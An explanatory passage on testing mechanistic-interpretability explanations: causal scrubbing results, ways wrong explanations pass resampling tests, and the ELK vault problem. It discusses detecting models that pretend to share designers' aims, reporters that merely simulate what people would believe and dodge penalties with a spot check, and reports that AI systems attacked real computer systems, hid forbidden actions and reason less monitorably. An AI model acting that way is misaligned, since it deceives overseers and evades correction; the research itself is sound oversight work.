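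Larger language models seem to handle parentheses less neatly. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many heads and neurons that each promote an answer independently. Some are reliable over a wide range of inputs, but others often promote the wrong answer, and the models make mistakes when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. An explanation that described only the reliable components would leave out the source of the errors, as the indirect-object circuit did.

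### Induction

Redwood's other experiment studied induction in a network with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The report, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, uses simpler hypotheses than the parenthesis experiment. Each interpretation is the network's own graph with some arrows removed, so the hypotheses specify which paths matter but not which features they carry, and every replacement is unrestricted.

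The researchers chose passages of web text ending in a word or word fragment after which induction often helps. They measured the loss on whatever came next in the real text, even when induction would have predicted something else.

They also used a different zero point. They ran the two second-layer induction heads on an unrelated text and left the rest of the network alone, instead of shuffling the outputs. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages below are shares of that 0.053 difference. This scale is much stricter because it excludes what the rest of the network can predict without induction. If the zero point had been a loss of 5, for example, any of the explanations below would have recovered at least 99%, and even running the induction heads on the unrelated text would have recovered 98.9%. The percentages for parentheses and for induction are therefore not comparable.

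An attention head has three inputs, called the query, the key and the value. The query is computed at the current position, and a key is computed at each position the head could attend to. How well they match determines where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies from there. According to the standard explanation of the "Nathan" example, the query at the later "N" depends only on that "N", the key at "athan" depends only on the first-layer head that records the previous piece of text, and the value depends only on "athan" itself.

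The researchers tested the claims about the three inputs separately and then together. After the standard explanation did badly, they refined it four times.

| Explanation | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Refinement 1: all first-layer heads contribute | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Refinement 2: the last three pieces of text count | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
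| Refinement 3: four first-layer heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Refinement 4: three heads act as if attending to the current piece | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard explanation ignores many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current piece of text. These heads change that piece's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads probably learned to read the changed version. The first refinement let all first-layer heads contribute to the query and value from the current piece, and to the key from the previous piece. Their attention patterns still came from the unrelated text, so the induction heads could use the first layer's usual effect but not how its attention varies between texts. This refinement nearly doubled the overall score.

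The second refinement let the query and key depend on the last three pieces instead of one. If two or three pieces in a row match an earlier passage, the next piece is more likely to match too, and the induction heads seem to use this.

The remaining problem was mostly with the query. Three first-layer heads often attend to every earlier copy of the current piece. For instance, when the word "Democratic" appears several times, one of these heads attends to all the copies. A first-layer head reads only the pieces of text, so attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the current piece. Using attention patterns from an unrelated text destroys this behaviour because the copies there are in different places. The third refinement avoided the problem by running these three heads and the previous-piece head normally for the query and key. The score rose to 91%, but the explanation became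 vaguer because it no longer specified what those heads do.

The fourth refinement restored some detail. The researchers split the output of the three copy-finding heads into the output the heads would produce if they attended only to the current piece, and a remainder. For the query, the researchers kept the first part and took the remainder from the unrelated text. They kept everything else the same as in the second refinement. The score was 86%, only five points lower than with the vaguer explanation.

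These results show why testing claims separately isn't enough. In the standard explanation, the claims about the value and the key looked fairly good at 90% and 79%, but the combination recovered only 35%. In the refined versions, the separate shortfalls nearly add up to the combined one. In refinement 2, for example, shortfalls of 13, 9 and 3 points would give a combined score of 75%, and the actual score was 76%.

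Some of the people who had proposed the standard explanation roughly predicted its low score when Redwood's researchers asked them to guess it, so they evidently regarded the explanation as a simplification. The path patching experiment on induction, which used a different score, led to a similar conclusion.

Variengien, who had helped find the indirect-object circuit, applied causal scrubbing to that circuit too. The test kept the circuit's heads, separated by query, key, value and word position, and gave the other heads a sentence with the same template but different names. It left all the MLPs intact because the original study had not examined them. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, later called the results mediocre.

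### Claims that causal scrubbing can't test

Causal scrubbing allows a replacement only if the two inputs have exactly the same value for the feature. This is awkward for continuous features. If a component encodes the temperature described in a text, an experimenter might want to swap 20.1 degrees for 20.2 and see little change, but the algorithm doesn't allow it. Redwood Research sees this as inconsistent, since the method requires perfect matches for replacements but accepts explanations that don't preserve performance perfectly. Splitting an activation into a prediction and a remainder avoids the problem in some cases. The researchers also experimented with a version in which some swaps are more likely than others, but hadn't settled how to combine two such hypotheses into one.

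The test is also limited because replacements have to come from the dataset. Suppose the claim is that a component responds to a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text in a large collection fits that description. The only permitted replacement is then the text itself, which changes nothing, so the claim can't fail the test. Experimenters can avoid this problem if they can write new texts with the required property.

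If two features always occur together in the dataset, they lead to the same replacements, so causal scrubbing can't separate them any better than simple resampling can. Even if they occasionally differ, confusing them may lower the score only slightly. In the parenthesis experiment, leaving out the check on the first parenthesis lowered the score by five points.

The algorithm can also be slow because it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output. Unrolling a large network is impractical for the same reason. A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true, since ignoring a correlation sometimes improves the scrubbed network's performance.

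### How the authors came to see the results

When Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, it expected the method to become a large part of its interpretability work. It also hoped the method could sometimes be used without anyone having to understand the explanation. For example, an automated search could look for explanations of why a weak but trusted model and a strong but untrusted one take similar actions. The structure of those explanations might then show whether the strong model was only pretending to share its designers' aims.

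A few months later, one of the authors wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were much lower, and the author thought it plausible both that the explanations were good enough for AI alignment work and that they were too incomplete to be useful. The author proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging them by whether they help with a further task, such as telling apart the different mechanisms that a model uses.

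Shlegeris was more negative in a later retrospective, but still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, and saw no simpler way to get one number for a whole explanation than to make every replacement at once. Shlegeris thought the main contribution was a set of negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon such research within months. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced, or would ever produce, a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and wished Redwood had never tried.

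Few other researchers adopted the method. Shlegeris suggested that it is moderately annoying to implement, that it makes people's explanations look bad, and that researchers in the field aren't very interested in checking whether explanations are faithful. An early commenter liked the method but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. An explanation can score badly even when it correctly identifies the main mechanism, because the network also uses many smaller ones.

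A coauthor agreed that low scores had discouraged people but pointed to successes on very small models. The coauthor had written a separate implementation to check published explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as on a clock), and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. These cases show that a good explanation can score well, so the poor scores elsewhere aren't simply due to a flaw in the test. Shlegeris's doubts concerned larger models, so these successes don't contradict them.

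Two large companies have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of directly solving problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely. Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

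Lindsey cites practical pressures. Developers have relied partly on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what led a model to act as it did, even if they have no complete account of how the model works.

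## When does a wrong explanation pass these tests?

Resampling tests all derive a prediction from an explanation and check it. A failed prediction counts against the explanation, but a wrong explanation can also lead to a correct prediction. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and most have at least a partial remedy.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Causal scrubbing usually reports a loss averaged over many inputs. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes these losses to 0 and 0.4. The average is still 0.2, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss even though scrubbing changed the loss on both inputs.

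Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, studied such cases on small calculations they wrote by hand, so they knew the right explanation in advance. They began with a case where the method works. A program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The right explanation had a scrubbed loss of 0, and the loss rose as explanations got more of the additions wrong.

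Causal scrubbing failed on a program whose answers were always 2 too high. The program's input was a list of digits followed by a last number, either +1 or −1, and the right answer was the sum of the whole list. According to the wrong explanation, the last number doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaced it at random.

| Last number in the input | Replacement | Share of runs | Normal error | Error after scrubbing |
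|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 both before and after, so the wrong explanation gets a perfect score. Random labels would give an average error of 6.

This kind of cancellation can only happen if the model makes mistakes. If the loss is already zero everywhere, scrubbing can't lower it on some inputs to make up for raising it on others. Scheurer and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with models that generalise poorly, and recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. In the example, inputs ending in +1 have an average error of 1 after scrubbing, and inputs ending in −1 have an average error of 3.

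Other ways of scoring would also expose the mistake. The average squared error rises from 4 to 6. Comparing the scrubbed output with the program's normal output, as path patching does, shows a change of 2 in half of the runs.

One reader of the post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary picks the worst swaps the explanation permits. Here the adversary could replace every last number with +1, which would raise the average error to 3. One of the post's authors agreed that testing the worst case would catch their examples, but expected it to give less information about how wrong an explanation is. A roughly correct explanation might permit one very damaging swap and then look as bad as a completely wrong one.

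### Different steps, same outputs

Quicksort and mergesort always produce the same sorted list, so the explanation "this part of the network sorts the list" will pass causal scrubbing whichever one the network uses. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this on a yes-or-no calculation about two digits. An explanation that described a different calculation with the same answers had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 0.49 for random labels.

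The explanation was right about what that part computes as a whole, but a reader may mistake it for a description of the steps. More detailed claims reduce this risk because they leave fewer possible implementations. The mistake matters most outside the test set, where two implementations that agreed on every tested input may give different answers. Scheurer and colleagues think an explanation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation that fits it.

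Interchange interventions can also miss differences in the steps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one intermediate value. The real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The explanation has m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3, so both give z = 2x + 3.

Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4. In the real system, the swap changes m to 8, and z becomes 11. In the explanation, the swap changes m to 12, and z is again 11. The two values of z match for every pair of inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. The explanation is wrong only about which number the activation stands for, and IIA doesn't test that.

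The remedy proposed by Méloux and colleagues is a score called the causal abstraction error (CAE), which requires a rule for translating between activations and the explanation's values. An experimenter sets a variable in the explanation to a chosen value, sets the matching part of the system to an activation that should represent this value, and compares the results:

CAE = average of D(result in the explanation, translated result in the system),

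where D measures how far apart two results are. If the rule is that m means the same in both, setting m to 6 gives z = 9 in the system and z = 7 in the explanation, which reveals the mistake.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) also require rules for translating in both directions between the network and the explanation. They divide the two into matching steps and compare them in four ways.

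| Check | What the experimenter does | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Translates the network's activation before a step and runs the explanation's version of that step | The translated activation after the step |
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the explanation from the start up to that step | The translated activation after the step |
| Component replaceability | Replaces one step of the network with the explanation's version | The network's final output |
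| Prefix replaceability | Replaces every step up to that point | The network's final output |

Each match must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error rate the researchers accept. Palumbo and colleagues note that causal scrubbing and IIA compare outputs and tend to omit the checks on internal results.

The checks on whole prefixes are necessary because errors can accumulate. If an explanation has 20 steps, each wrong on 5% of inputs, and no two steps are wrong on the same input, then the explanation goes wrong somewhere on every input. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known study of a network for modular addition tested the steps individually but not in combination.

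They applied all four checks to that network and to a small transformer of their own, which decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They concluded that the transformer reads the clauses in its first block and then tries different true/false assignments for the variables. Both explanations satisfied the checks.

### Parts that an explanation wrongly leaves out

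Explanations often include the parts of a model that produce an answer but leave out those that can block it. For example, a network might approve a payment unless its fraud detector fires, which it does for 1% of payments. If an explanation leaves out the detector, a resampling test replaces the detector's activation with its activation on a random payment.

The decision is wrong if the detector should have fired and the replacement doesn't, or the other way round, which has a probability of 1% × 99% + 99% × 1% = 1.98%. The explanation matches the network on about 98% of payments even though it omits the only part that ever rejects a payment. If the dataset contains no fraud, it matches on 100%. If half the payments are fraudulent, it matches on only 50%, so the omission is easier to detect in a dataset with more of the rare cases.

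An explanation can score higher on a performance measure by leaving out parts of the model that hurt performance. This happened with the logit difference when ACDC missed the heads that lower the correct name's score. A measure that counts any departure from the full model's output as an error doesn't have this problem.

Méloux and colleagues tested omitted parts more directly. In one of their examples, the explanation is that x determines m and m determines y. The real system has two further parts, a and b, and computes

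y = m OR (a XOR b),

where a XOR b is true if exactly one of a and b is true. Normally both are false, so this backup route does nothing. Resampling a and b from normal runs would insert only "false" and leave it undetected.

The full version of CAE sometimes gives the omitted parts random values, such as Gaussian noise for a continuous variable and a random true or false for a logical one. This activates the backup route and reveals the omission. A version of CAE without this step missed the omission no matter how many interventions the researchers made.

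The drawback of the extra step is that random values can push a system into states that never occur in practice. Avoiding such states was the original argument for resampling. In another of the experiments, the random values also raised the error of the correct explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the wrong one. The step is most useful for studying what a network might do in unfamiliar situations, where a route that is inactive on the test data could become active.

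### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A swap can also create a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input. It has three hidden units with values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x,

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected. The output would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so they call it dormant. The input reaches the output only through h₃.

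With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing h₃ alone changes the output to 5, as expected. If an experimenter instead swaps the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, h₁ + h₂ must rise from 1 to 5, so the swap adds 2 to each unit. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The swap gives exactly the predicted output without changing h₃. The direction varies with the input through h₁ and affects the output through h₂, though neither unit carries information from the input to the output in a normal run. DAS looks for directions whose swaps have the predicted effect, so it can find one like this.

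Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the MLP block in layer 8 lies between the steering heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search that block for the steering heads' signal about the position of the repeated name, swapping activations between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

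| What they replaced | Reduction in the logit gap | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing one direction within it cut the logit gap by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no influence on the MLP's output, which they recommend as a check. They expect the problem to be common because an MLP block in this model maps 3,072 activations to only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the space, therefore have no influence on the output.

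The developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the check can reject a direction that everyone accepts, such as h₃ in the copying network. This direction has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If they remove that part, the same swap raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

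That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using directions of length 1, and removing part of a direction shortens it. Restoring its length raises the output to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because the network has a single output and only one direction in its hidden layer is not disconnected. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though it may in larger networks.

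Wu and colleagues' stronger objection to the GPT-2 result is that DAS in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large reduction in the logit gap needn't change any answers. For example, moving the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap, but that name is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes half the gap is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

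In another experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction is likely to work only for that pair, and they recommend fitting on many examples and testing on new ones.

Replacing the whole MLP is the simplest of these controls. It shows that the MLP as a whole doesn't carry the position signal, but it can't rule out two opposing signals within the MLP that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would regard such cases as interesting facts about the network rather than illusions. In either case, a successful swap shows that a direction can control the output, but showing that the network normally uses it this way requires further evidence.

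### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate activations before swapping them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* asks what happens without that restriction, and proves that any algorithm for a task can then pass as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
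- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions suggest that such a result is possible because the activations identify the input. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input from them and compute any intermediate value that the algorithm requires. After the swap, it can return an activation that produces the predicted output, because one always exists. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

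The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. A map that had to memorise every case would fail on new inputs, so the paper also tested whether gradient descent finds maps that work on them. It used reversible neural networks as maps, and the results were close to the worst case.

One experiment used the indirect-object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm determines whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two, then chooses the other name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task. Yet with flexible maps, the algorithm had an IIA of 100% on models of every size before training, when their weights were random.

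For the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The results for hierarchical equality were similar, though less extreme. With linear maps, the algorithm with both verdicts fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores the verdicts. With flexible maps, that difference disappeared because the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in all three layers. On a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached more than 80%. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed around 50% even with flexible maps, apparently because the maps were too small, so in practice not every algorithm can be made to fit.

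Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test informative again, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. The paper finds no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Restricting the maps also doesn't prevent the dormant-pathway problem, which requires only a single direction. A practical control is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the score is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

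Even without such flexible maps, several explanations may fit the same network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Méloux and others that one circuit can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits. Passing a test then shows that an explanation is among those that fit, and researchers still have to compare it with the alternatives.

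Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two models work the same way without first explaining either of them. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, then check whether the activations of one model's variants resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other model's variants. If not, Sun and Toneva treat the models as equivalent.

The method was tested on transformers programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted the numbers. All the models were at least 96% accurate, but models with different algorithms had low similarity scores, averaging 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The activations therefore contained information about the algorithm that the answers did not. However, the method requires knowing which parts can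 safely be changed, so a mistake about the circuit could produce variants that no longer work in the same way.

### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose an explanation passes all of 10,000 random tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, but not that it is zero. If the network uses a branch once in a million runs, 10,000 random runs will miss it 99% of the time. It would take about 3 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

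Méloux and colleagues measured how many interventions it takes to detect a wrong explanation, using transformers that a compiler had built to rank the numbers in a list. The wrong explanation made a mistake only when the first number was the smallest, which has a probability of 1/ℓ for a list of ℓ numbers. Detecting the mistake with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions. The number of interventions depended on how rare the mistake was, not on the size of the transformer.

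These calculations assume that the researchers fix the number of tests in advance and choose them at random. In practice, people look at the results as they come in, stop when the score looks good, and focus on inputs that seem likely to cause trouble. Each of these habits can bias an ordinary estimate.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to allow for them. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The aim is to estimate the average score over that whole population. With n random tests fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

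√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 10,000 tests and a 5% risk, this is 1.4 percentage points.

If the researcher might stop at any time, the margin has to hold at every possible stopping point simultaneously. Asiaee divides the 5% risk (δ) among these points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. The margin after 10,000 tests then grows to 3.4 points.

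A betting method gives much tighter limits if the scores vary little. For each possible failure rate m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is lower. At the largest bet Asiaee allows, each test without a failure multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + m/2, and each failure multiplies it by (1 + m)/2. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out m as soon as the gambler reaches $20, however many tests that takes.

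For m = 10%, this takes about 62 tests without a failure. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the method rules out rates above about 0.06%. Being able to stop at any time therefore only doubles the earlier limit of 0.03%.

The researcher can also test suspected failures more often and correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose a certain kind of swap makes up 1% of the population, and the researcher devotes 30% of the tests to it while drawing the other 70% as usual. These swaps now make up 30.7% of the tests, so each gets a weight of 1/30.7, or about 0.03, and every other test gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the failure rate in the original population. The researcher may use all earlier results to choose the next test, but has to choose it before seeing its score.

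Asiaee tried the method on compressed versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. When each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with half the units agreed with the original 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% agreement, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. When that chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and no compressed version could be certified at 90%. The choice of interventions therefore affected the results far more than statistical uncertainty did.

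Concentrating on likely failures didn't save time overall. In one comparison, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor version agreed less than 70% of the time. A method that learned from earlier failures needed 118, although the learning method was faster in three of the five trials. To certify a good version, random sampling needed 1,217 tests and the learning method needed 3,800.

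A score with a valid margin of error can still be a poor test of an explanation. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee certified that restoring three heads recovers at least 90% of the preference for the right name. Other heads could still do the same job, and the result doesn't show how the three heads work.

Rare failures also barely change an average, even after someone has found them. If a researcher guesses what triggers the one-in-a-million branch, tests concentrated on that trigger will reach it almost immediately. But the weighted failure rate will still be about one in a million, so the explanation will still score nearly perfectly. If the branch could do serious harm, the researcher needs to report it separately.

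### Trying the tests on systems with known mechanisms

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right explanation, so it is hard to tell whether a test has accepted a wrong one. Méloux and colleagues therefore compared more than thirty scores on ten kinds of simulated system whose explanations are already accepted. The systems included a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, a compiled transformer and the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. For each system, they wrote wrong explanations or altered the system so that the right one no longer applied.

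Scores based only on outputs, or on how much information the internal states contain, were unreliable. The scores based on causal abstraction did best. Six smaller experiments then tested particular mistakes, most of which leave ordinary outputs unchanged.

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without testing omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that affects the result | Missed | Missed | Detected |
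| Omits a backup route | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Claims an effect that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong only about states that never occur | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Denies an effect that exists | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Two of the results for IIA don't fit its usual definition, though the result for the wrong intermediate value does. IIA normally inserts only values that occur on real inputs, so it shouldn't detect a mistake about states that never occur. It should detect an explanation that denies a real effect, because a swap would change the system's output but not the explanation's. The version of IIA in these experiments therefore probably differs from the usual one, and the table is weak evidence about how IIA performs elsewhere.

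CAE's success also needs some qualification, because the same researchers designed the score and the six experiments. In the main comparison, they set the thresholds for passing and failing after seeing the results. Most of the ten systems have no omitted parts, so only the logic circuit, the gene network and the small experiments test CAE's most distinctive feature.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong explanations, but the researchers had supplied the correct translation between each system's states and the explanation's variables. For a trained network, someone has to find that translation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE alone can't rule out a translation made complicated enough for a wrong explanation to pass.

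## Can resampling expose a reporter that only predicts what people will believe?

In simple cases of the vault example, swapping activations between scenes distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator, because they use different parts of the predictor's state. But the result depends on which relationship the experimenter tests and on where the human simulator gets its information about the video.

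### The label and the state

On an ordinary scene, a reporter's answer matches both the label a person would give after watching the video and what the predictor's state represents about the diamond. These relationships are separate but easy to confuse, because both hold throughout training.

The test uses two scenes that people can label. On a quiet night, the diamond stays in place and the predicted video shows it. In theenactment of a theft, a clumsy thief takes the diamond and the video shows a bare pedestal. The experimenter keeps the video from the quiet night but replaces all the predictor's other activations with their values from the theft. The direct translator now answers that the diamond is gone, because the variables it reads come from the theft, while a human simulator that reads only the video still answers that the diamond is there.

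The human simulator's agreement with the label is therefore narrow and local in the sense defined earlier. The activations that hold the video guarantee this agreement, whatever values the rest of the predictor takes. The direct translator agrees with the label only because of a long chain from the diamond through the light and the camera to the person watching. If the experimenter replaces the video, the label changes but the translator's answer stays the same. A search for reporters that match the labels for local reasons would favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

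The relationship between the answer and the state should be local. But testing this directly requires knowing which activations represent the diamond, which is what the reporter was meant to identify. Swaps between labelled scenes partly avoid this problem, because the label of a trusted scene also shows what its state represents.

A human simulator can work without reading the finished video. Christiano and colleagues give code for one in a world that runs on the Game of Life. People there see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, while the predictor's state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The direct translator determines whether an object is at a certain place by adding up the probability of the histories in which the object's pattern of cells is there. The human simulator counts the live cells in each of the same histories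 and works out which objects a person would infer from the counts. It never uses the predictor's finished output, so holding that output fixed doesn't affect it.

In the vault example, a simulator could rebuild the video from the predictor's earlier steps in the same way. The table gives each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the hidden theft, the diamond is gone but a doctored camera still shows it on the pedestal.

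| Video from | Other activations from | Direct translator | Simulator that reads the video | Simulator that rebuilds the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Quiet night | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quiet night | Clumsy theft | No | Yes | No |
| Quiet night | Hidden theft | No | Yes | Yes |

The rebuilding simulator matches the direct translator on every swap between scenes that people can label. The two differ only on the hidden theft, and the experimenter would have to know it was a theft to use it as a test. People could stage a theft, but only with tampering they can think of, and a simulator of a more thorough observer would pass that test too.

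An experimenter could still look for unlabelled scenes with identical predicted videos and check whether the reporter's answers differ. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward reporters for this kind of sensitivity. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person watching the video would think there was a 1% chance of an undetected theft, the reporter answers "no" for about 1% of states, chosen without regard to where the diamond is. Resampling would show that its answers depend on the state, but not that they are right. An interchange intervention would need a prediction of the new answer, which nobody has for these scenes.

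Nobody seems to have run these swaps on a predictor and reporter like those in the vault, so the reporters' behavior in the table is inferred, not measured. The swaps also create combinations that the predictor would never produce, such as a theft in progress with a video of a quiet night. A trained reporter might respond to them in a way that fits none of the columns.

### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

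The prize contest ran in January and February 2022. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming the counterexamples already on ARC's list, and ARC later described a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues already suggested penalising a reporter more heavily the more predictors it works with. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which gives gibberish in a predictor where those nodes mean something else. A human simulator needs only the nodes that hold the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way.

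Nobody can count the predictors, so the algorithm measures how easily it can find a simpler one:

1. Let a predictor imagine what follows from a real opening clip and a set of actions. Have a person ask a question about the result, and score how plausible the reporter's answer looks.
2. Define a predictor's cost as its complexity plus the implausibility of the answers that the reporter gives with it.
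3. Starting from the real predictor, use gradient descent to find an alternative with the lowest possible cost.
4. Penalise the reporter by the real predictor's cost minus the alternative's cost, plus the reporter's own complexity.

People would also need to check whether the predictor assigns sensible probabilities to events. Otherwise the search could select a predictor that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen, since a reporter can easily describe such a future plausibly.

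The bad reporter can avoid this penalty by using a spot check. It memorises what the predictor should look like and inspects a random piece of it before each answer. It simulates a person if the piece matches and gives a nonsense answer otherwise. The reporter then works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty for working with others. However, memorising the predictor makes the reporter more complex, so the outcome depends on how long the predictor's description must be.

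Suppose, for illustration, that the human simulator has a complexity of 30 and the direct translator has a complexity of 60, and that all the answers look plausible, so only complexity counts.

| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor's complexity is 100 | Penalty if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 100 − 20 + 30 = 110 | 20 − 5 + 30 = 45 |
| Human simulator with spot check | 100 − 100 + 130 = 130 | 20 − 20 + 50 = 50 |
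| Direct translator | 100 − 90 + 60 = 70 | 20 − 18 + 60 = 62 |

The direct translator beats even the spot check when the predictor is complex, but loses to both of the others when the predictor is simple. A predictor can be simple to describe and still hard to translate. If it models individual atoms, for example, the same few laws cover all of them, but it takes a lot of work to specify which arrangements of atoms are a diamond. Christiano and colleagues don't consider the question completely settled, because such a predictor would also need a description of the world's initial state, including the people in it, and this description can't be short.

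### Letting the reporter define an intervention

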